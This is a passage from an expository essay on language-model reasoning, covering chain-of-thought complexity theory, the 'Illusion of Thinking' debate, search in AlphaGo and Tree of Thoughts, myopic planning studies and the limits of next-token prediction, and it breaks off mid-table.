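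Computer scientists have made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, as long as the number of gates doesn't grow too fast. The class NC¹ includes every problem in TC⁰ and allows the depth to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

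*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations. It simplifies both by using remainders after division by a prime, so only finitely many numbers can occur. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can directly answer either task at every input length, even if its width grows polynomially with the input. A transformer that writes out the steps can solve them with constant width and only five layers for arithmetic or four for equations. In experiments on these tasks and two others, models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, while models trained on worked steps learned the tasks and handled somewhat longer inputs than those in training.

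Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed that the model stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do. Without written steps, such a model can't tell whether a long enough string contains an even number of 1s. With *T* written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can. The proof builds a model that writes one token per gate: it looks up the gate's two input values among the earlier tokens, then computes the gate's output and writes it as the next token, which later steps can use.

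They also trained transformers to combine a series of shuffles of five objects. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. The models that wrote out their steps might have had an advantage simply because their training data included the intermediate results. To test this, the researchers trained another group to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back as input. On the tasks that seem to require sequential work, this group always did worse than the models that wrote and reread their steps.

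The number of steps matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different amounts of writing add for an input of *n* tokens:

| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most, with no known problem where the steps help |
| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, such as following a series of shuffles |
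| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results assume that the precision of the model's numbers can grow with the logarithm of the total length. The positive results, but not the negative ones, also assume an idealised form of attention, a small change to how the layers normalise their inputs, and a rule that a token can't attend to itself. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

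More recent proofs use more realistic models. In their August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta list a proof that a transformer with standard softmax attention and unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. They also say that connecting such results to the behavior of trained models is still a central challenge. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that next-token training finds them. The result that no fixed transformer works at every length also doesn't rule out that a large model can directly answer every question of the size people usually ask.

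### Shortcuts within a single pass

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) at MIT studied what trained models do inside a single pass. They used a task like the shell game, in which someone shuffles cups and asks where each one ended up. They took small language models, mostly with about 160 million weights, and trained them further on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after each shuffle without reading back their earlier answers.

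A person would probably follow the cups through one shuffle after another. To see whether the models did the same, the researchers trained small programs to read the current arrangement out of the activations at each layer, and replaced some activations with ones from another run to see whether the answer changed. They found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. The models had instead learned to merge neighbouring shuffles. Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single combined shuffle, so one layer can merge the first with the second and the third with the fourth, and the next layer can merge the results. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles combined, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles.

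Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects, and then found the answer among the remaining 60 by merging. The order of the training examples could determine which method a model learned.

Merging is exact, so a model that uses it isn't guessing. With both methods, however, the models were perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then got much worse, and the ones with the even-or-odd trick generally did worse on long sequences. The decline fits the theory, since merging needs more layers as the sequence grows. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) notes that model size made little difference and suggests that larger models would behave similarly. That is a fairly long extrapolation from small models specially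 trained on one artificial task, and the study leaves open whether models follow situations in ordinary language the same way.

### How errors add up

Writing out steps lets a model do more sequential work, but it can make a mistake at each step. If each step is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the answer, a chain of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the model catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, for example by going back to an earlier step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chain succeeds about 90% of the time. At 1,000 steps, the success rate is back to about 37%. Catching 90% of mistakes therefore allows chains about ten times as long at the same success rate, and longer chains need more accurate steps or better checks to maintain it.

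Real mistakes aren't independent. A model that misreads the question at the start may repeat the misreading each time it checks its work, so self-checking can fall well short of the 90% in the example. Outside checks, such as running a program, are less prone to this problem.

In long chains about uncertain matters, the starting point also affects the final probability less with each link, and checking the steps cannot fix this. Suppose the river floods with a probability of 0.2 when the gates are closed and 0.9 when they are open, a difference of 0.7. Opening the gates then raises the chance of a closed road by only 0.49, from 0.24 to 0.73, because the second link also passes on only 0.7 of any difference. After ten links of this strength, the starting point changes the final probability by less than 0.03, even if every prediction along the way is correct. In a proof or a program, a correct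 step is certain, so this loss does not occur. This is one reason to expect long chains to work better in mathematics than in political forecasting.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested long chains on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two colours of checkers along a line, taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat, and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

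Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write long chains with versions of them that don't, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. On small puzzles, the versions without long chains did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Long chains helped on medium puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both versions on large ones. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the chains got shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models lack generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

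The collapse is less surprising given that each extra disk doubles the number of moves. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake at around move 100, which is what an error rate of 1% per move would produce. At that rate, a model would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and ten disks almost never. The fit is rough, because Claude was nearly perfect at five disks and went wrong before move 50 at twelve, so its error rate seems to rise with the size of the puzzle. The river crossing is harder to explain this way, because Claude failed with only three pairs of people, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large river puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare on the web.

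A reply appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the failures come from the design of the test:

- **Length limits.** A move takes about 10 tokens, so the 64,000 tokens available run out at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen admits that the collapse came well before that, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. He suggests that the models chose to abbreviate, and quotes one that stopped to keep its answer short. That may account for some of the failures but not for wrong moves early in a solution.
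- **Impossible puzzles.** With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the river crossing has no solution, yet Apple's test counted these cases as failures. This is a real mistake, and it invalidates that part of the results. It doesn't explain the failure with three pairs.
- **The form of the answer.** Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens. He had too few trials for good statistics.

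The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model that writes it shows that it can state the method, perhaps from memory. Apple's test required the model to write out every move, which for 15 disks means 32,767 moves without an error. Most people who understand the puzzle would fail that too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models of the time were unreliable at long, exact execution, but poor evidence that they couldn't reason. The models used by both sides date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the eight-disk threshold shouldn't be read as a limit on the systems of 2026. An agent that can run its own code doesn't need to write out the moves itself.

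### Does the written chain produce the answer?

In its analysis, Apple treated the chains as a record of the model's working and looked for where correct and incorrect solutions appeared. But a chain may help a model answer correctly without being an accurate record of how it did so. The model might use its written steps to reach the answer, or reach the answer some other way and write steps that merely look right.

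When a model solves a problem that needs more sequential work than its layers can do in one pass, the theory implies that the tokens it wrote must have carried intermediate results. Results from its last layer can get back to its first layer only through those tokens. A row of dots is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries nothing back. Li and colleagues use this to explain why replacing the steps with dots didn't help in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

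On easy problems, the model may already have the answer after one pass. When the tokens do carry the result, they need not carry it in their plain meaning, since the choice between two ways of wording a step can also pass on information. The MIT experiments suggest that the computation within each pass can be quite unlike a step-by-step account. Shojaee and colleagues also mention studies in which models' written thoughts didn't match their final answers. So a chain can be necessary for the answer and still be an incomplete or misleading description of how the model got there.

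Li and colleagues cite experiments in which worked examples with incorrect steps still improved a model's answers, as did simply telling it to think step by step. They infer that the form of a chain matters at least as much as its content. But the mistakes were in the examples, and the model then wrote its own steps for the new question. The experiments show that a model needs little prompting to write a chain, but not that it would do equally well if its own steps were wrong.

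To test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps, an experimenter has to change those steps. In the cafeteria problem, the experimenter could replace 23 − 20 = 3 with 23 − 20 = 4 and let the model continue. If it answers 10, the answer depends on the written step. If it still answers 9, the answer may not depend on that step, or the model may have corrected the error. Asking the same question without a chain helps distinguish these cases, because a model that can't get 9 directly must have used something in the text.

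A model can also do more sequential work without writing out its steps. A looped transformer, for example, runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. This unwritten computation is usually called *latent thought*. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that, with the same number of rounds, looped transformers can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can. Such a model could carry out a long calculation and leave no written steps to examine.

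## Do these systems explore alternatives?

In one arithmetic puzzle, the goal is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The obvious start is 3 × 8 = 24, but the remaining 3 and 8 can't then be used without changing the total. The solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). Its first step, 8 ÷ 3, gives an awkward fraction, about 2.67. Subtracting that from 3 leaves exactly one third, and 8 divided by one third is 24. A solver that starts with 3 × 8 and never tries a different first step will fail even if all its arithmetic is correct.

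Each step of the puzzle replaces two numbers with one, so every line has three steps. The first step has 36 options, because there are 6 pairs of numbers and 6 ways to combine each pair (add, multiply, subtract either way, divide either way). The second step has 18 options because three numbers remain, and the last step has 6. This gives at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 lines. Because the numbers repeat, only 14 of the 36 first steps are distinct, and 8 ÷ 3 is the only one that can lead to 24.

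The length of the lines is the depth of the search, and the number of options at each step is its breadth. An ordinary program can check all 3,888 lines in a moment without judging which ones look promising. A language model would need about 117,000 tokens to write out every line at 30 tokens each, so it needs an evaluator that scores unfinished lines to select which ones to continue. Here a sensible evaluator is likely to get the order wrong, because having 24, 3 and 8 left looks nearly finished, while 8/3, 3 and 8 looks hopeless. If the evaluator discards the fraction, no later step can reach the solution. If it only ranks the fraction low, the solver can still reach it by backtracking, which means returning to an earlier point and taking another option.

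### Search in game programs

Search is easiest to see in programs that play board games, because ordinary software stores the tree of positions and decides where to look next. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position, and a game lasts about 80 moves. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaGo dealt with this. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

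AlphaGo reduced the breadth of its search with a policy network, a neural network that gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from online games to predict the human player's move, and it was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. AlphaGo reduced the depth of its search with a value network, which estimated the likely winner from a position, so the program didn't have to follow every line to the end of the game.

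Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. It builds the tree through many simulations, each of which has four stages:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree by repeatedly taking the move with the highest score.
2. Expansion. When it reaches a position at the edge of the tree, it can add the moves available there, each with the policy network's probability.
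3. Evaluation. It estimates the value of that position by averaging the value network's output with the result of one very fast simulated game.
4. Backup. It adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path.

The score in the first stage is

*a* = argmax [*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*)], where *u*(*s*, *a*) ∝ *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that played move *a* in position *s*, *N* is the number of those simulations, and *P* is the policy network's probability for the move. The second term favours moves with a high *P* and shrinks as the program revisits them.

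Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1. Move A has a probability of 0.6 and an average result of 0.50 over nine simulations, so its score is 0.50 + 0.6/10 = 0.56. Move B has a probability of 0.3 and a result of 0.45 from one simulation, so its score is 0.45 + 0.3/2 = 0.60. The program therefore simulates B next. If that simulation returns 0.25, B's average falls to 0.35 and its score to 0.35 + 0.3/3 = 0.45, and the program goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it visited most often.

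DeepMind trained one policy network to predict human moves, then trained a second by having a copy of the first play against earlier versions of itself. The second network won more than 80% of its games against the first, but AlphaGo's search worked better with the first. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people pick out a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrates on the single best one. A search benefits from variety because it can compare several moves before choosing, whereas a network playing without search has to be right the first time.

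DeepMind then dropped the human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and, according to DeepMind (2017), beat the version that had defeated champions by 100 games to 0. Its successor AlphaZero, described by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, learned chess, shogi and Go with one method. A single network outputs both the move probabilities **p** and the expected result *v*. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

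*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where *z* is the actual result and **π** is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The first term corrects the evaluator. The second moves the network's first impression of a position towards the conclusion that the search reached after looking ahead, so the next search starts from a better first impression. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

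In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. The programs ran on different hardware, so this ratio is only a rough measure of efficiency, but it fits Newell and Simon's view that a good generator can replace much of the search.

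### Language models inside a search

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a language model both to generate steps and to evaluate them, while an ordinary program kept track of the tree. They tested this with GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games of 24. Given one prompt, the model proposes next steps, each an equation with the numbers that remain. Given another, it rates whether those numbers can still reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It might rate 5, 5 and 14 "sure" because they add up to 24, or 1, 2 and 3 "impossible" because they are too small. The program samples each rating three times, keeps the five best candidates, and repeats.

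Yao and colleagues used a depth-first version for crosswords, which have more steps. The program extends the most promising partial solution until it is complete or the model rates it as hopeless, then backtracks.

| Method | Games of 24 solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one correct answer in 100 chains | 49% |
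| Tree search keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree search keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

The fourth row is pass@100. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem is correct. If GPT-4 had had a 4% chance of solving each game, 100 attempts per game would have solved 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%, of them. They actually solved 49%, so the 4% was an average over some games that the model solved fairly often and others that it almost never solved. Independent attempts can't use information from earlier failures, and about 60% of the chains made the game unwinnable with their first equation. Tree search helps because the program can discard a bad first equation before building on it.

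The row above also shows that GPT-4 wrote a correct solution at least once for about half of the games, but its most common answer was right for only 9%. Extra attempts are useful in the game of 24 because anyone can pick out a correct answer by doing the arithmetic, but they are much less useful for problems that have no such check.

Searching also takes much more computation than writing one chain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 70 positions per game with four model calls each, or around 280 calls. The 100 chains are therefore a fairer comparison than the single one, although a chain is longer than a call in the tree. Yao and colleagues ran these tests in May 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released o1, so the low scores for single chains come from models without reinforcement training on long chains. Researchers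 still build on the method, and *Framework of Thoughts* (2026), for example, rebuilds it as a graph that changes while the program runs.

A harness can also run several agents in parallel on the same problem. If the agents never see one another's work, this is repeated sampling with longer attempts, and pass@k measures what it can achieve. If the harness monitors their progress, stops some of them and passes a useful partial result to the others, it is searching in the same sense as AlphaGo, except that each step is hours of work instead of a single move. The harness needs a way to identify which partial results are useful, which is usually the hard part in open-ended work.

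### Search written into the chain of thought

In a tree of thoughts, the outside program decides when to go back. A model can also write the whole search, including the dead ends, as a single chain. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, argued that language models rarely learn to do this because most training text shows the finished solution and leaves out the failed attempts.

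Researchers tested whether a language model can learn to search using Countdown, a version of the 24 game in which the target varies. They ran twelve simple search programs on 500,000 problems with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100, and recorded each run as text, including every option tried and every return to an earlier point. Only about 57% of the runs reached the target. They trained a transformer with 250 million weights from scratch on these transcripts, and an identical model on correct solutions alone, with a solution for every problem. On new problems, the model trained on search transcripts solved 51.27%, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on correct solutions.

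The transcript model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from, but its task was harder. The programs have exact arithmetic built in, while the model has to predict the result of every operation, and it made about two arithmetic errors per transcript. The positions it visited overlapped with those of any single program by at most 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it wasn't simply copying one of them. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further on its own attempts, rewarding correct ones, and the resulting models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the twelve programs had solved.

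Part of the gap between 51% and 26% probably comes from length. A clean solution follows one line of three steps, while a transcript can contain dozens of lines. The two figures alone can't separate the effect of backtracking from the effect of more attempts. That would require giving the solution-only model as many attempts as fit in the same number of tokens.

Transcript length also limits the method. With five input numbers, a transcript can reach 60,000 tokens, but the model's context window held only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that Stream of Search keeps its transcripts short by using programs that follow rules of thumb, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Such rules would probably rank 8 ÷ 3 low in the opening puzzle.

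A later paper led by Gandhi, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), looks for four behaviors in the text of a chain of thought: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. In the opening puzzle, a chain backtracks when it abandons 3 × 8 because that leaves a 3 and an 8 unused. It works backwards when it finds that 8 would have to be divided by one third to give 24. Making one third from 3, 3 and 8 is then a subgoal, and checking that 3 − 8 ÷ 3 equals one third is verification. Working backwards is especially useful in this puzzle because it shows the need for a fraction that looks hopeless at the start.

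Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement training creates these behaviors or only makes them more common. They are easy to find in text because they come with typical phrases, such as "this approach won't work." But a model can write such a phrase without doing the check or changing its plan, so counting phrases gives at most a rough idea of how much the model searches.

### Look-ahead inside the network

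Some systems play very well without writing or storing a search tree. The stronger of AlphaGo's two policy networks, choosing each move in one pass, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. One pass of AlphaGo's value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many simulated games played with the stronger policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

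In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights on 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the possible moves. The transformer chose its moves without a search program and reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess. Stockfish produces its scores by searching, so the search took place before training and the network learned to predict the results. Similarly, AlphaZero's training adjusts its network towards the share of visits each move received in its own search.

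A network like this might recognise good moves directly, or it might work out continuations inside its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines this question in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine. A small program trained to read the network's activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Replacing the activations on the squares of those future moves with ones from an altered position harmed the network's choice of current move much more than doing the same on most other squares.

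The chess results are good evidence that the network computes and uses at least part of a future line before it moves. They are weaker evidence of search in the strict sense, because a network can follow one line without comparing it with others. They also may not transfer to language models, which can reach correct answers by quite different methods, as in the MIT shuffling experiments.

### How much search the written chains contain

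Two recent studies measured search in the written chains of reasoning models. The broader one, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including backtracking, verification and forward chaining (working from the known facts towards the goal). The study used GPT-4.1 to mark the passages where each element appeared in 192,709 chains. Nearly 170,000 of these were text chains by 16 models with openly available weights, and the rest involved images or sound.

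Nearly all the models commonly used forward chaining and step-by-step ordering, whatever the problem. On open-ended problems, such as diagnosing a fault or designing a policy, they used a narrower range of elements than on arithmetic, although successful chains on open-ended problems used a wider range. On diagnosis problems, the most common chains went straight into forward chaining, while the successful ones first picked out the relevant details and matched them to what is known about the subject.

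Kargupta and colleagues also measured how strongly each element was associated with correct answers, where zero means no association. On algorithmic problems, backtracking had a slightly negative score of −0.05. This doesn't mean that backtracking does harm, because a model has more reason to backtrack when a question is hard or when it has already made a mistake, and both make a wrong answer more likely. Logical coherence appeared in 91% of chains but was only weakly associated with success. Human annotators who read some of the chains found that models often identified contradictions without dealing with them properly.

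The researchers also asked 18 people to think aloud while solving some of the same problems. One problem was whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. One participant saw that both corners are the same colour while every domino covers one square of each colour, and finished in 166 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632 tokens, counting squares along the diagonal and checking its count several times. More generally, annotators saw models repeat checks and return to paths they had already explored. A long chain can therefore contain a lot of backtracking but very few distinct alternatives.

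The comparison with people uses only 30 annotated chains, and people thinking aloud leave out much of what they think. An AI model also applied most of the labels and judged most of the answers. The effect of changing the prompt is more informative. Performance on open-ended problems rose by up to 66.7% when the prompt set out the structure found in successful chains. The models could evidently use these methods but often didn't unless prompted.

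*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a single game in much more detail. In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose it because it is probably much rarer in training text than chess. They had 27 models play one another, four games per pair, and analysed the 14 whose full chains they could read. This excluded GPT-5 and the Claude models, which return only summaries. The researchers then used GPT-5 to convert each of the 9,696 chains into a tree of the moves the player had considered. On 140 chains that a person also converted by hand, GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6% of cases and matched it entirely in 75%.

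Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also built larger trees and won more when set to a higher reasoning effort, with its weights unchanged. The average maximum depth ranged from 1 to about 3.5 moves across models, compared with four to six for people in an earlier study. When Chen and colleagues used both depth and breadth to predict win rates, breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth added nothing detectable (p = 0.82). In people, search depth grows with expertise.

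Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models acted on the deeper parts of their trees. Suppose that move A looks excellent, worth 5 points, until the opponent's reply brings it down to −3, and move B looks worth 2 and is still worth 1 after the reply. A player who carries the later values back up the tree chooses B, and a short-sighted player chooses A. The researchers put both kinds of player into one formula:

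*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ × (the best *V* among the next positions for whoever is to move)

Here *h* is a simple score based on the lines each player has begun to build, and γ measures how much the later positions count. With γ = 1 the formula uses the full tree, and with γ = 0 it ignores everything after the first move. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. On turns where the short-sighted and full-tree versions predicted different moves and one was right, the short-sighted version was right 1,236 times and the full-tree version 512 times. In the earlier study of people, the full-tree version predicted better.

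In a further experiment with three models, the researchers deleted parts of a chain and had the model choose again:

| What the researchers removed | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| Only the closing paragraphs that announce the decision | 0% to 2.1% |
| Those and everything about the largest rejected option | 0% to 1.2% |
| Those and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| Those and only the deeper look-ahead on the chosen move | 2.5% to 4.5% |

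The third row shows that the written analysis affects the choice, but also that the models often picked the same move without any analysis of it, presumably based on the position and the opening remarks about threats. The fourth row supports the finding that the deeper look-ahead has little effect.

This analysis could understate the role of depth in at least two ways. First, a paragraph that mentions only the candidate move may still contain a verdict that the model reached by looking deeper, and such paragraphs stayed in the chain for the fourth row. Second, the trees may be incomplete, because a model may write down one reply by the opponent and leave out a stronger one. Carrying values up from an incomplete tree gives poor estimates, which would make the full-tree formula predict badly even for a player who uses depth sensibly. The human depths are also not directly comparable with the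 models' depths, because the earlier study inferred them by fitting a mathematical model to people's moves, while Chen and colleagues read the models' depths from text. Neither method can capture look-ahead that a network does in its activations without writing it down.

Chen and colleagues offer a few explanations for the short-sightedness. Carrying values back up a long written tree may be hard for a transformer, or the models may judge moves by immediate threats. Short-sightedness may also be a sensible policy, because a model that loses track of the board after a few moves is better off ignoring its predictions that far ahead. One could test this last explanation by giving the model a tool that displays the exact board after each imagined move. If faulty predictions are the cause, γ should rise with the tool. If γ stays near zero, the problem is more likely how the model uses what it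 has written.

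## What does next-token training fail to teach?

The models that played four-in-a-row short-sightedly all started out as base models. Next-token training scores a model only on the next piece of text, so it may be what makes them short-sighted. The main argument against this is that a system can't predict text well without also learning about whatever produced the text.

### The case for prediction

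Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system trained to predict what people write might surpass them. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". In his view, what people write depends on their thoughts, their feelings and the way they act, so a good enough predictor has to model those too. Someone could then ask the model what a person of great insight would do, and it might be able to extrapolate from ordinary people even if no such person exists.

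The argument depends on the predictor being good enough. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. If only one token in a hundred takes real understanding, a model can get that one wrong, predict the other ninety-nine, and still have a very low loss. Sutskever has since shifted his emphasis. In a later interview with Patel, published in November 2025 as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

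In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a training process shapes a system without describing its thoughts. He points out that evolution selected people for reproducing, yet someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. The same holds, he argues, if the brain learns largely by predicting what its senses will report next, as a prominent theory in neuroscience proposes. His example from AI is a study by Anthropic's researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model tracks its place in the line as a position on a spiral in six dimensions, and compares quantities by rotating such spirals. Although the task is next-token prediction, this method looks nothing like a table of which word usually follows which.

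Alexander's essay is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the training method alone that a model can't think. But it doesn't show which methods a model will learn from that training, and he accepts that people and AI systems may differ in important ways because they learned from different prediction tasks.

### The five-path problem

The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so a next-token predictor can in principle represent even carefully planned text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) accept this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, but they designed a simple task in which training doesn't find such a predictor.

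The task uses a graph in which several separate paths lead out from one starting point. With five paths of three steps each, the graph might be:

- 10 → 31 → 4 → 77
- 10 → 52 → 8 → 19
- 10 → 66 → 25 → 3
- 10 → 90 → 41 → 58
- 10 → 14 → 73 → 36

The prompt lists the 15 links in random order, followed by the start (10) and a goal (say, 19). The model has to write the path 10, 52, 8, 19. This is easy to solve backwards, because only 8 leads to 19 and only 52 leads to 8.

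During next-token training, however, the model's input includes the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. When the model predicts 8, 52 is already in its input, so it only has to find the link that starts with 52. It can find 19 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The cheat doesn't help with the first choice, 52, because five links start at 10. If the model divides its probability evenly among them, its loss is ln 5, or 1.61, on that token and close to zero on the other two. The average loss is 0.54, the same as if the model had given each correct token a probability of 58%, but it finds the right path only 20% of the time.

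Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba (which isn't a transformer) on 200,000 graphs with random labels. The models fit the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they were about as accurate as choosing a path at random, which is right about 1 time in 5 when there are five paths. To test whether the models had only learned to continue a path from a given step, the researchers gave them a random first step as if it were correct. In nearly all settings, the models then followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

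The loss penalises a wrong first step, but the model doesn't learn to avoid it because it must get several hidden steps right at once before its first choice improves. Suppose a path takes four backward steps and the model could use any of ten operations for each step, only one of which is right. Only one of the 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations helps. If training scored each backward step separately, there would be only 4 × 10 = 40 options to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the first choice grows exponentially with the number of steps.

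They also say that no outside program could get a plan out of such a model, which seems too strong for this task. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the five first steps, 20 independent attempts have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of including the right path, and a program can easily check which path ends at the goal. Guessing works here because there's only one decision to make. If the path forked in two at each of ten points, a random attempt would succeed on average once in 1,024 tries.

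Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two remedies. First, they replaced the answer in the model's input with meaningless tokens during training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. In most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data. On some easier graphs, though, they learned the task, starting with the steps nearest the goal, and did well on new examples. Second, they had the model write the path backwards from the goal. Even models trained from scratch then learned the task, because each step followed from the one before.

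### What newer methods and models do

Since 2024, researchers have tried many changes to the training objective to address this problem. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, though the models still wrote one token at a time when used. On graphs with two paths, accuracy stayed at 50% with next-token training. Predicting one extra token raised it to 100% with 500,000 training examples. On logic puzzles that require choosing true or false for each variable so that all the conditions hold, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven predicted tokens. On Countdown, the number game, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

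In a small model, they found that training to predict several tokens taught the first layer to look at the goal and the second to find the step before it. They also tested a tree that branches at every point, where copying the previous step doesn't help. Next-token training began to work there, but predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings, so removing the copying shortcut can't fully explain the advantage of predicting several.

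DeepSeek-V3 was among the models trained with multi-token prediction, so DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiments started from a base model that hadn't learned from next-token prediction alone.

Multi-token prediction doesn't always solve the path problem. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models trained to predict up to four tokens failed on the hardest graph, which had five paths of length five, after training on 300,000 examples. The only method with perfect accuracy trained the model to predict the order in which tokens would appear. Diffusion models start from a masked sequence and can fill in its tokens in any order. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), they came close to perfect on five paths, but their training was unstable because only some orders give a useful signal.

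Making models larger helps less than one might expect. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far models could look ahead on such graphs without writing any steps. It counted a model as successful at a given depth if the model did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of paths, so models may not perform reliably at the depths in this table.

| Model | Greatest depth above chance |
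|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch (1.6 million weights) | 3 |
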